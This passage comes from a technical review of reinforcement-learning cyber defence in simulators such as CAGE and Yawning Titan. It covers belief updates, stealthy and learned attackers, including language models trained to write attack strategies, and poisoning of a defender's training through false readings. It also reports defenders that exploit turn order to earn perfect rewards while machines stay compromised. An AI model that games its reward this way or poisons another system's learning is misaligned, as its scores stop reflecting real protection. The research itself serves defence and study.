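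Later designs have also changed how the defenders divide the work. HC-MARL, a 2026 system by Qu, He and colleagues, uses seven defenders, one for each defended subnet, so no defender covers the whole headquarters. According to Rice and colleagues, its two-level version scored −131.6, and adding a third level on top gave −146.2. Both scores are averages over only ten runs, and neither beat H-MARL Expert. Splitting the headquarters also changes the problem, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of five-defender teams. Most of the system's lead over its competitors came from a filter that uses signs of compromise to restrict which actions a defender may choose. Without the filter, the three-level version's score fell to −388.5.

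### Planning over a graph

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on KEEP by adding planning in *ACDZero*. Like KEEP, ACDZero turns each defender's observation into a graph whose nodes are machines, subnets, ports and files. Messages from teammates become features of the subnet nodes.

C-POMCP, the search method from the previous section, needs a working simulator of the network and 30 seconds for each decision. ACDZero avoids both by learning its own approximate model and searching only during training. At each training step, a defender does the following:

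1. It compresses its graph observations into a list of numbers that stands for its guess about the situation.
2. It imagines 16 possible futures. A learned model predicts how the list would change after each action and what reward would follow.
3. Within each future it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Q is the average predicted result and N counts visits, much as in C-POMCP's formula, while P is how much the current policy favours the action.
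4. It counts how often the search chose each action and trains the policy to imitate those proportions.

In use, the defender drops the search and runs the policy alone, at normal speed.

| Team | Mean score |
|---|---|
| PPO with the standard vector | −597.28 |
| Graph baseline (KEEP's leaderboard score) | −193.68 |
| ACDZero, search but no imitation step | −175.23 |
| ACDZero | −150.03 |

The paper reports a 29.2% improvement over the graph baseline. ACDZero lost 43.65 fewer points than the baseline, which is a 22.5% reduction. The larger percentage seems to come from dividing by ACDZero's smaller loss. The other measures also favor ACDZero. Attackers carried out Impact 1.28 times per episode, against 2.45 for the baseline, and the average time to recover a machine fell from 59 steps to 46. ACDZero still took far longer to clean up than the twelve or so steps a quiet attacker needs.

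It is less certain how much of this gain comes from planning. ACDZero with its search removed scored the same as the baseline, −193.68, with the same standard deviation. Two separately trained teams would almost never agree to two decimal places, so the score probably didn't come from a new run. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's scores vary about three times as much between episodes as the ACDZero paper reports for its baseline. The 44-point gain is smaller than the differences they saw between retrainings of KEEP, so confirming it would take several training runs of ACDZero with and without search.

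Each defender also plans without explicitly considering what its teammates might do. Its learned model takes only that defender's own action as input, so the predictions account for the other four defenders' actions implicitly at best. The defender can plan to restore a server, but it can't compare that with having a teammate close the link the attacker is using.

The baseline results suggest that a defender gains more from a better record of its own zone than from any current way of working with other defenders. PPO lost 597 points in Li and colleagues' test, where each defender read the standard vector. Singh and colleagues' locally trained team, which also used PPO, lost about 180 with an observation that kept old alerts and recorded the results of Analyse. The two groups trained their teams differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of more than 400 points is much larger than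 any gain reported for messages, shared critics or planning.

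## Can an attacker profit from what the defender cannot see?

An attacker can profit from a defender's uncertainty by acting when the defender is least likely to respond. Most of the methods described so far assume an attacker with a fixed strategy, which would not do this deliberately. To study attackers that do, researchers return to the partially observable stochastic game and usually assume that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts and past actions, while the defender sees only the alerts. Game theorists call this one-sided partial observability.

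Real attackers know much less than an all-seeing one. Even in CAGE 4, the attacker can't be sure which services are decoys. But a defence that limits its losses against an all-seeing attacker will lose no more than that limit against a less informed one. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), which presented the first algorithm for a class of these games, gives this worst-case guarantee as the reason the games matter for security.

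### What hidden information is worth

An invented example shows how much an attacker can gain. In each round, the defender either checks a server or waits, and the attacker either attacks or stays away. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The defender loses 10 points if it waits during an attack, loses 3 if it checks when there is no attack, and gains 2 if it catches an attack. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

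A defender that could see attacks would check only when one was under way, so the attacker would stay away and nobody would lose anything. If the defender cannot see attacks, both sides have to randomise, because the attacker would always attack if the defender never checked, and would stay away if it always checked, so the checks would be wasted. The table gives the equilibrium. The two sensors also raise a false alert in 1% of rounds without an attack.

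| What the defender sees | How often the attacker attacks | How often the defender checks without an alert | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Alerts for 25% of attacks | 25% | 58% | 1.8 |
| Alerts for 75% of attacks | 50% | 16% | 0.5 |
| Every attack | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Checking is worthwhile once the defender believes the probability of an attack is above 20%. In the first three rows, the attacker attacks just often enough to keep that probability at exactly 20% when there is no alert. With a better sensor, the absence of an alert is stronger evidence that there is no attack, so the attacker can attack more often before checking becomes worthwhile. The attacker still gains less, because the sensor catches most of the attacks.

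### Thresholds on both sides

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler study a version that unfolds over time. The attacker chooses when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender has a fixed number of defensive actions, which it must use in order, starting with the one that carries the smallest penalty and ending with one that cuts off all outside access. Each action makes the intrusion more likely to end. The defender is penalized for acting when there is no intruder and for every step it leaves an intruder alone.

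The defender updates its belief almost as a POMDP agent would, but the formula now includes the attacker's strategy π_A:

b′(s′) = C · Z(o | s′) · Σ_s Σ_a b(s) · π_A(a | s, b) · T(s′ | s, a)

Here Z is the probability of the alerts observed, T is the probability of moving to state s′ given both sides' actions, and C makes the beliefs add up to 1. The same alerts therefore justify different beliefs depending on the attacker the defender expects. A long period without alerts will reassure the defender much more if it expects the attacker to strike at once than if it expects the attacker to wait for a quiet moment.

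Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender's best strategy still uses thresholds on its belief, as it did against a fixed attacker, and that the attacker's best strategy has thresholds too. The attacker can calculate the defender's belief, so it can work out how likely the defender is to act. It starts an intrusion when that probability is low and leaves when it gets too high.

Fictitious self-play searches for these strategies by having each side repeatedly learn the best reply to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Since a few thresholds describe a whole strategy, the search is small, and the method beat a leading general-purpose algorithm on this problem.

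The attacker in this model controls only its timing. The distribution of alerts depends on whether an intrusion is under way, and the attacker can't choose a quieter way of breaking in. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore protects against an intruder who times the attack well, but it doesn't show how to respond to one who also chooses quieter tools.

### Why the worst case is easier to solve

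An all-seeing attacker is more dangerous than an ordinary one, but the game against it is easier to solve. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explain that when both players see only part of the state, each must form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and about the other's beliefs about its own, without end. A fully informed attacker already knows the defender's observations and can compute its belief exactly. The defender's belief b is then enough to summarise the past, and the value of the game satisfies

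V(b) = min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[R] + γ · Σ Pr(a, o) · V(b′)

where π_D is the defender's strategy, a its action, o its observation, and b′ the updated belief. V is a convex function, so an algorithm can trap it between a lower and an upper bound and keep working where the gap is widest.

The difficulty is the number of states. In Horák and colleagues' example, an intruder moves through a network towards a target while the defender relocates a decoy called a honeypot. Any combination of machines may be infected, so a network of n machines has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, or about a billion for 32 machines. They replace the full belief with one number per machine, the probability that it is infected. This loses some information, because "either A or B is infected, but not both" and "both or neither" can give the same two numbers but call for different responses. The method lets the attacker choose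 the worst belief for the defender that fits the numbers, so it never overstates what the defender can guarantee. In their experiments, the method lost less than 1% in quality and handled much larger networks.

*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of algorithm to zero-sum games in which neither side sees everything, and proves that it gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, though that time can be very long. *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy* (Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2020) takes a more practical approach for robots under cyberattack. Because optimal strategies can need unlimited memory, it gives each player a fixed number of memory states, and the resulting strategy may not be optimal.

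### Does stealth pay?

In CAGE 4, the attacker can scan fast or slowly. A slow scan is a third as likely as a fast one to raise an alert but takes three times as long. Singh and colleagues compared four scripted attackers. The default attacker chooses between the two scans with equal probability, the stealthy one always scans slowly, and the aggressive one always scans fast. The fourth scans like the default but always chooses Impact over the milder action that degrades a service. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, and lower scores mean more damage.

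| Defending team | Default | Stealthy | Aggressive | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policies, critics with local information | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 |
| Single policies, critic with global state | −245.7 | −217.5 | −256.0 | −333.0 |
| Specialists, hand-written rules choose | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 |
| Specialists, learned policy chooses | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 |

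The stealthy attacker did less damage than the default one against three of the four teams and about the same against the other. For the first team, scores vary enough between episodes that the 14-point gap between stealthy and default could be due to chance, but the 62-point gap between stealthy and aggressive is too large for that. The attacker that always chose Impact did the most damage to every team, so what an attacker does with a machine seems to matter more than how quietly it gains access to it.

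Singh and colleagues attribute the weak results for stealth to the time it takes. A fast attacker needs about seven steps to scan a machine, break in and gain root access, and a slow one needs nine. The quiet scan also hides very little. In CybORG's published example, the break-in itself raised three events, so the defender may still notice the intruder a few steps after a quiet scan. Many defenders also learn to discount scan alerts, since most of them can be false.

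Longer episodes alone wouldn't make stealth worthwhile. Suppose an attacker takes a machine in T steps, holds it for H steps until the defender evicts it, and then starts again. It holds the machine for a fraction H/(H + T) of the time, however long the episode lasts. T is 9 for the slow attacker and 7 for the fast one, so stealth increases that fraction only if it makes H at least 29% larger. Longer episodes favour stealth when it lets the intruder stay for good, because the intruder then spends the extra steps only once while the damage continues to accumulate.

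An attacker might also do well to take machines early and wait, because an Impact harms the defenders most while the zone's mission is active. None of the four scripts does this, because each follows the same probabilities throughout. Rice and colleagues' table of the standard attacker's probabilities shows that it also never uses Withdraw, the action that erases its presence. CAGE 4 results therefore test quiet scanning but hardly test the other ways of hiding.

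Whether an attacker profits from staying hidden also depends on how the simulator rewards it. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a stealthy attacker that escalates gradually and tries to keep its foothold. The paper's simulator, Cyberwheel, can reward an attacker once for an action or again on every later step. With the baseline settings, the attacker gets 50 points for an Impact and nothing for keeping its foothold, so a learning attacker has little reason to be patient.

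### The same actions in a different order

Changing an attacker's priorities can increase the damage it does far more than changing its scans. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but escalates sooner, prefers damage to further exploration, and keeps returning to machines it already controls. Both reference defenders lost about six times as many points against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and that of Singh and colleagues' expert team fell from −136 to −843.

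Rice and colleagues also tested a version of Wrecker that kept the same action probabilities but picked machines at random, as the standard attacker does. KEEP scored −317 against it. About 86% of the extra damage therefore came from Wrecker returning to machines it already held.

The defenders' limited view seems to account for much of this loss. Rice and colleagues added a rule that could read the true state and restore compromised machines. When it gave orders only to defenders that were free to act, it recovered 67% of the loss that Wrecker had added for KEEP and 59% for the expert team. The same rule made little difference against the standard attacker. The experiment had no equally active rule without access to the true state, so some of the gain may come from restoring more often rather than from knowing where to restore.

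### Attackers that learn

Wrecker is a hand-written script that doesn't adapt to the defender it faces. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write attack strategies as code. The system runs each strategy against a trained defender in a simulator, and the model learns from the results. Its attacks made the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders several times larger on average and wiped out nearly all the reward of a Cyberwheel defender. The model also learned to abandon targets that behaved like decoys, which makes decoys less useful as a source of strong evidence.

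Masukawa and colleagues barred the system's code from reading hidden facts, such as which services are decoys, so it doesn't rely on the all-seeing assumption. But it needs many practice runs against the same defender it will attack. An intruder could practice this way with a copy of the defender, which it might have if the defender were a commercial product, but would find it much harder on a network it could enter only once.

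In the same study, an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did far less damage to the CAGE 4 defenders than the language model's strategies did, and against one of those defenders it did less than the default script. Against the Cyberwheel defender, it did about as much damage as the language model's strategies. A defender may therefore withstand a learned attacker only because that attacker learned poorly.

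Results also depend heavily on the network. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers built from two reinforcement learning policies, one to plan and one to act, with attackers built from language models that had no training on the task. The table shows how often the best attacker of each kind disrupted at least one machine.

| Network | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
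|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, against the expert team | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

Every attacker broke into at least one machine in every episode, and the attackers differed only in what they achieved after that. On the largest network, the reinforcement learning attackers almost never gained root access. In CAGE 4, one of the language model attackers gained root access in every episode but disrupted a machine in only 2% of them.

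Disrupting one machine in a 500-step episode is a weak test of an attacker, and the comparison doesn't include a scripted attacker. A rough comparison with one is possible for CAGE 4. The reinforcement learning attackers carried out about 2.3 successful Impacts per episode against the expert team, while Singh and colleagues counted 0.9 for the default script. The language models were fairly small open ones, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

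### Misleading a trained defender

An attacker can also exploit what the defender does see. Outside security, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that an opponent in simulated physical contests could beat a well-trained player by moving strangely, without playing competently. In some of these contests, the player did better when it could not see the opponent's position. A trained policy can react badly to observations unlike those in its training, and an opponent that controls some of what the policy observes can look for observations that make it perform badly.

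On a network, a defender can similarly be misled into attacking its own side. According to *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), intruders use a network's own legitimate tools and distort the data that monitoring systems collect, which can lead automated defences to treat harmless activity as an attack.

In CAGE 4, an attacker could gain more by provoking needless restores than by attacking directly. If the defender restored every machine that raised an alert during ten fast scans while the zone's mission was active, it would lose about 125 points and be busy for nearly 40 steps. In the ten steps those scans take, the attacker could carry out Impact at most five times, for 50 points. No trained defender restores machines that readily, but some waste a lot of effort. Singh and colleagues found that their team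 of single policies with local critics cleaned up uninfected machines 28 times per episode and infected ones about 10 times. Their expert team, which cleans up only after finding signs such as malicious files, cleaned up uninfected machines about 2 times and infected ones about 6 times. To provoke the expert team, an attacker would have to leave convincing false files, which is harder than setting off an alert.

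### Poisoning the training

An attacker that can interfere with a defender while it is still learning can teach it the wrong lessons. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a software-managed network of 100 machines. Unusually, the defender sees the whole layout and has a detector that finds 90% of compromised machines, while the attacker knows only 34 or 51 of the machines. The defender learns to isolate machines to keep the attacker from reaching a critical server, while leaving as many other machines as possible connected to that server. Without interference, it keeps 92 machines connected when the attacker knows 34 and 82 when the attacker knows 51.

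The attacker can't see the defender's neural network, so it trains a substitute on the part of the layout it knows. At each training step, it uses the substitute to find the false readings that would make the right action look worst, then marks up to two clean machines as compromised and up to two compromised ones as clean. Han and colleagues found that this could poison the defender's training even with the attacker's limited knowledge.

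The countermeasure applies the attacker's method in reverse. The defender looks for the readings that, if reversed, would make its preferred action look best, and trains on the corrected data. It doesn't need to know which machines the attacker can see, though checking every machine lengthens training. The countermeasure reduced the damage considerably and did little harm when there was no attack. It assumes that the defender's current preference is roughly right, which is least likely early in training.

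Defenders that learn in a private simulator don't face this attack. But fitting the simulator to recorded traffic, or letting the defender keep learning after deployment, gives an intruder already on the network a way to influence what the defender learns.

### Training both sides together

A defender trained against one script learns that script's patterns, and an obvious remedy is to train it against an attacker that also learns. McDonald (2023), in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, applied this idea to CybORG. Letting both sides learn at once can produce a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each side keeps countering the other's latest strategy and neither improves overall. McDonald used fictitious play, which trains each new policy against a large pool of past opponents. The right measure of success is exploitability, which is how much worse a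 policy does against its worst possible opponent than the best policy would. Researchers can estimate it by freezing the policy and training a new opponent to beat it.

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, evolved attackers and defenders for CAGE 4 by repeatedly varying the best ones. Each side reached higher peaks and held them longer when it evolved against a fixed opponent than when both sides evolved. With both evolving, each side's highs and lows were smaller and its scores fluctuated. The higher peaks may come from exploiting the fixed opponent's particular weaknesses, so they don't show that evolving both sides together is worse. A fairer comparison would test defenders from both setups on attackers that neither had met. The runs were also small, with populations of ten and episodes of 75 steps instead of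 500.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains attackers to use new actions, then retrains defenders against them. The retrained defenders earned significantly better rewards, let fewer attacks succeed, and remained robust to the original fixed attackers.

Some parts of a defender may need little retraining when the attacker changes. Singh and colleagues found that their Recover specialist, which acts on clear signs of compromise, could be reused unchanged against other attackers. The Investigate specialist learned a different strategy for each attacker because each produced a different pattern of alerts, but brief further training was enough to adapt it. All four attackers followed fixed probabilities, and Singh and colleagues left adaptive attackers for future work.

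### Revising the guess during operation

A defender can also hold several conjectures about its opponent and revise them as evidence comes in. Hammar's thesis includes Conjectural Online Learning, a method for defending against long campaigns by skilled intruders. The defender gives each conjecture a probability, updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and plans a few steps ahead using its current beliefs.

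Suppose a defender thinks it equally likely that it faces a noisy attacker, which raises an alert on 30% of steps, or a quiet one, which raises an alert on 5%. The noisy attacker has a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of raising no alerts in ten steps, and the quiet one has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). After ten steps without an alert, the defender should be about 95% sure that its attacker is quiet.

The true attacker might match none of the defender's conjectures. Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender then settles on the conjectures that best fit its observations, which may still be wrong. An attacker that knows how the defender learns could also act quietly until the defender expects only quiet behavior, and then change its behavior. This would in effect poison the defender's learning without falsifying any data.

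### Limiting what the defender may do

Designers can also accept that attackers will sometimes fool the defender, and limit the harm a fooled defender can do. Zhang and colleagues' system must complete set steps to gather evidence before it allows disruptive responses. One policy proposes responses to threats, and a second, more cautious policy produces arguments against them. When the two disagree or the evidence is thin, the system can pass the decision to a person.

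On a set of recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless events, compared with between 8.4% and 11.2% for three earlier systems. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were genuine. These figures imply that about six in seven test events were attacks. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, where intrusions accounted for two in every 100,000 log records, only about one in a thousand alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be genuine. The attackers in recorded traffic also can't respond to the defender, so the test doesn't show how the system copes with an attacker trying to deceive it.

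Requiring evidence also gives a real intruder more time, and an attacker that knew the rule would try not to leave that evidence. Capping how many machines the defender may restore in a given period limits the disruption an attacker can provoke, however convincing the deception, but it also slows the defender's response when many machines really are compromised.

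## How does missing information affect training?

During training, a defender acts on what its sensors report, while the simulator scores it on the true state of the network. Kiely and colleagues give the CAGE 2 score for one step as

R = −0.1 · (U − 1) − S − B − 10 · I

U and S are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers, respectively, on which the attacker has root access. The formula subtracts 1 from U because the attacker always holds its starting machine, which the defender cannot clean. B is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker has just stopped the operational server. If the attacker gains root access to one more ordinary machine and one server, the defender loses 1.1 points at every step until it removes the attacker from them, even if no sensor has raised an alert.

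Only the training algorithm uses this score, much as some critics use the hidden state during training and are then discarded. But the policy still learns the value of its evidence entirely from this score, which a real network cannot supply.

### What a hidden score teaches

Training cannot separate two situations that produce the same observation, so it averages over them. With enough practice, the estimated value of action a after observation o approaches

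Q(o, a) = Σ_s P(s | o) · Q(s, a)

where P(s | o) is how often state s lies behind observation o in the simulator, and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward for taking a in s. Nobody has to label alerts as true or false. The defender tries different responses to the same alert many times, and training favours the one with the best average score.

In the earlier example on beliefs, a first alert meant a 34% chance of an intruder. Suppose restoring the machine loses 3 points and leaving an intruder in place loses 10. Ignoring the alert then loses 3.4 points on average, so the defender learns to restore. On a network where clean machines raise false alerts on 2% of steps instead of 1%, the chance of an intruder after a first alert drops to 20%. Ignoring the alert there would lose only 2 points on average, but the defender trained on the first network still restores and loses 3.

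In the simulator, more training would fix this. On a live network, an operator can count restores and stopped services but not the machines that an undetected intruder controls. A defender that kept learning from only those counts would be penalized in full for every restore but rewarded for only some of the benefit, so it would probably drift towards restoring too little.

Training also determines which inputs a policy relies on. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, trained CAGE 2 defenders and then withheld parts of the observation. Without the record of which machines had been scanned, their defender's average score against Meander, the exploring attacker, fell from about −18 to −45. Without the record of the attacker's access to each machine, it fell to −781. The defender had learned from the hidden score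 that evidence of a break-in matters far more than evidence of a scan, which is sensible, but it performed very poorly when evidence of a break-in was missing.

### Crediting the right action

The score tells the training algorithm how much the defender lost, but the algorithm has to work out which action was responsible. PPO usually rates an action by

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

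where δ is the gap between what happened and what the critic expected, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back credit and blame reach. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise twelve steps after an action counts 48% as much as an immediate one. A surprise fifty steps later counts 5%. Twelve steps is the length of the quiet attacker's route in CAGE 4.

Missing alerts make this credit assignment problem worse. If an alert arrives early, the critic can lower its forecast at once, and the blame falls on recent actions. If the critic receives no sign of the attack until a server stops, the temporal-difference error δ stays near zero until then. Most of the blame then falls on the defender's actions just before the outage, even though the real mistake may have been leaving a link open forty steps earlier.

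CAGE 2 reduces the problem by penalizing the defender for a compromised machine as soon as the attacker has root access. CAGE 4 mostly delays penalties until the attacker does damage. Under the TTCP rules, an attacker with root access can use Degrade to make users' work on a machine fail much more often, so the defender loses reward through scattered failures.

Long actions add a second difficulty. A restore that takes five steps ought to receive the rewards of all five:

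r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V

where V is the critic's forecast for the step after it ends. KEEP, the graph-based CAGE 4 team, handles this differently. According to Rice and colleagues, its training program skips a defender while it is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to the defender's next decision. At headquarters, where a needless restore loses about 3.3 points in failed work, roughly 2.7 of them would go to whatever the defender does next. Restore looks cheaper than it is, and the next action looks worse.

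A defender trained on the standard vector also can't see whether it is busy itself. The simulator deducts a point for a Restore even when it discards the action because the defender is busy. The learning algorithm then attributes rewards and penalties to an action that the simulator never carried out.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect on learning by training KEEP from scratch with and without its check for busy defenders. They used four pairs of runs that started from identical networks, and scored both versions with the check on. After 100 updates, the version without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by between 454 and 1,654 points. From 200 updates on it was behind in all four, and at 400 it averaged −708, compared with −458 for the version with the check. Feedback at every step seems to speed up learning early on and misdirect it later, though the experiment doesn't isolate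 the cause. All four pairs would agree in direction by chance one time in eight.

### Detailed rewards and simple ones

Since the simulator has complete information, its designer can reward or punish almost anything. Most designers use "dense" rewards, which score many conditions and actions at every step. "Sparse" rewards cover only one or two outcomes. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense and sparse rewards in two simulators. They set up Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, as a chain of 2 to 50 machines with an attacker that attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. In MiniCAGE, a faster, repaired version of CAGE 2, they used the B-line attacker, which heads straight for the key server. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of settings and tested each defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

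Different rewards produce scores on different scales, so the defenders are compared by the number of machines the attacker held at the worst moment of each step. Lower numbers are better. The table gives averages for defenders trained with PPO, with decoys available.

| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan, all sizes | Yawning Titan, 50 machines | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds nothing | 2.69 | 9.75 | 1.29 |
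| +1 if it holds nothing, −1 if it holds everything | 2.00 | 6.58 | 1.35 |
| −1 if it holds everything | 10.29 | 26.76 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each machine it holds | 6.29 | 17.78 | Not tested |
| Detailed penalties for machines and actions | 6.21 | 16.06 | 1.41 |

The conditions differ slightly in MiniCAGE, where the +1 also requires the attacker to still be in the user subnet, and stopping the operational server triggers the −1. MiniCAGE uses CAGE 2's detailed penalties.

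The two rewards that include a +1 did best. They suit this problem because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an untrained defender collects the reward immediately and learns to keep it. A reward that only punishes disaster gives a defender less to learn from as the defender improves and meets fewer disasters. The sign of the reward matters little. When Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the simplest reward, so that it was never positive, the results on a ten-machine network barely changed.

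Dense rewards can also set odd trade-offs. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine once carries the same penalty as letting the attacker hold a server for one step or a user's machine for ten. Bates and colleagues argue that this pushes defenders to neglect users' machines, which the attacker has to pass through first, and the MiniCAGE policies are consistent with that explanation.

| Average per 100-step episode | Simplest reward | CAGE 2's own reward |
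|---|---|---|
| Attacker's root access, user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's root access, enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's root access, operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Operational server stopped | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restores of user machines | 63 | 16 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 3 | 57 |
| All restores | 66 | 86 |

Defenders trained on the simplest reward kept the attacker among the least important machines and restored less often, although nothing in their reward discouraged restoring. But they let the attacker stop the operational server, the worst outcome in this network, about nine times as often. Their average over the worst 5% of cases was also worse, at 3.11 machines compared with 2.02 for CAGE 2's own reward. The claim that sparse rewards lower risk holds in Yawning Titan but not, on these figures, in MiniCAGE.

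The dense-reward defenders in the comparison were also weak. They averaged −0.99 points per step on CAGE 2's scale, or about −99 per episode. Every entry in Kiely and colleagues' table used dense rewards and lost fewer than 60 points against the same attacker over 100 steps, and the best lost about 11. Bates and colleagues used standard settings without tuning them, which treats both reward types equally but leaves open how sparse rewards would compare with well-tuned defenders trained on dense rewards.

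For a defender with poor visibility, the MiniCAGE results matter more than the larger gains in Yawning Titan, where the observation lists which machines the attacker holds. Even a simple reward depends on hidden facts, because giving +1 for a clean network requires knowing that the network is clean.

### Who moves first

The common measure uses the worst moment of each step because the attacker and defender take turns within a step. In both simulators, the attacker normally moves first and the defender second, and the simulator then computes the observation and the reward. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, neither the observation nor the reward reflects the takeover.

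Bates and colleagues trained and tested defenders in Yawning Titan under three turn orders. In the third, the side that moved first was random in the first step and then alternated each step, so the attacker regularly got two moves in a row.

| Order within a step | Simplest reward | +1 and −1 | −1 per machine | Detailed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.13 | 5.65 |
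| Defender first | 0.27 | 0.61 | 2.98 | 3.99 |
| Alternating | 6.91 | 4.50 | 11.75 | 13.24 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker compromises a machine on nine steps in ten and even a perfect defender can only restore it afterwards. The defenders with the simplest reward achieved this score by restoring a machine on all 100 steps. They earned a perfect reward of 100, even though a machine was briefly compromised on about 90 of those steps. A real intruder could use that time to copy a file or steal a password.

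When the defender moves first, it can prevent attacks instead of repairing them, and training with the same reward produced defenders that placed a decoy on 99 steps out of 100. Changing the order of moves therefore changed the best strategy from repair to prevention. The fixed order is a feature of the simulator, and real networks have no equivalent because attackers and defenders can act at any time. The experiment tested defenders only under the order they had trained with, so it doesn't measure how badly a defender that learned to restore would do if the order changed.

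The poor results under the alternating order suggest that uncertainty about timing is hard to overcome through training. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid turns where they can, and otherwise to test how sensitive their policies are to turn order. They mention one continuous-time environment, R3ACE, but it runs only on a very small problem.

### Learning the script

Missing information causes the least trouble for a defender that can look up the answer. The probability of the true state given an observation, P(s | o), depends on how the attacker behaves. In CAGE 2, the attacker follows one of two active scripts, so a defender that identifies the script early has much less to infer.

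Four of the first six entries in Kiely and colleagues' table were hierarchical agents, which pick a specialist for the attacker script they face. The second entry instead had many policies vote on each action. Foley and colleagues describe one hierarchical design in detail. If the attacker scans two different machines in the first four steps, their agent treats it as Meander, and otherwise as B-line. This works because Meander looks around before it attacks, while B-line scans one machine and breaks in.

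They also built a learned version, which keeps a running score for every four-step sequence of observations and picks the attacker that has most often been correct for that sequence. Both methods identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier selector, a neural network trained with PPO, recognised B-line 77% of the time and never recognised Meander. After one decision at step four, the defender can use the matching specialist for the rest of the episode.

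The specialists do badly in the wrong match. These are average scores over 100 steps, with the two best B-line specialists shown separately.

| Defender trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |
| B-line, first version | −14.43 | −145.26 |
| B-line, second version | −12.95 | −269.64 |

The policy that did best against B-line did worst against Meander. Reinforcement learning favors policies that rely on whatever best predicts the loss, and an attacker's next move in a nearly fixed script is a better predictor than a noisy sensor. Suppose an attacker always goes from the same workstation to the same server. A defender that restores the server three steps after the first scan will do well in every training episode, whether or not it has seen any sign of trouble there, but that timing won't help against an attacker that moves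 differently.

Decoys offer a similar shortcut. Kiely and colleagues found that the voting entry mostly used one type of decoy against B-line, which keeps repeating its planned attack, and spread several types across the network against Meander. Claypoole (2025) found in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that well-placed decoys in this simulator block up to 94% of the exploits that would directly give the attacker privileged access.

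The defender trained against Meander did much better in the other match, losing about 25 points against B-line. Foley and colleagues suggest that Meander's wandering forces the defender to explore widely too, so it learns more general habits. Variety in the attacker's behavior seems to help teach a defender to use evidence. The next section covers a harder test, how defenders cope with attackers they have never met.

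### Advice from a language model

Early in training, a defender learns slowly because the score reveals that something is wrong without showing what to do about it. Martinez and colleagues tried to supply the missing hint with a language model that takes part only in training. Their system works as follows:

1. The defender plays 2,048 steps with ordinary PPO. The system notes each step at which the attacker newly takes a machine, which it reads from the machine-by-machine breakdown of the reward.
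2. After 20 such rounds, and then every tenth round, it sends up to 20 of the worst recent cases to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with no more than three for any one machine.
3. The model recommends Analyse, Remove or Restore for each machine. In CAGE 1 it can also recommend a decoy.
4. Before the next update, the system adds a bonus of at most 0.01 points to the steps where the defender had already chosen a recommended action. Related actions earn a smaller bonus.

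The model never chooses actions, and a run of 300,000 steps queries it only about 13 times. The bonus is also too small to make it worthwhile for a defender to let machines be compromised so that it can recover them, since the attacker gains 0.1 points per step for holding even one user machine.

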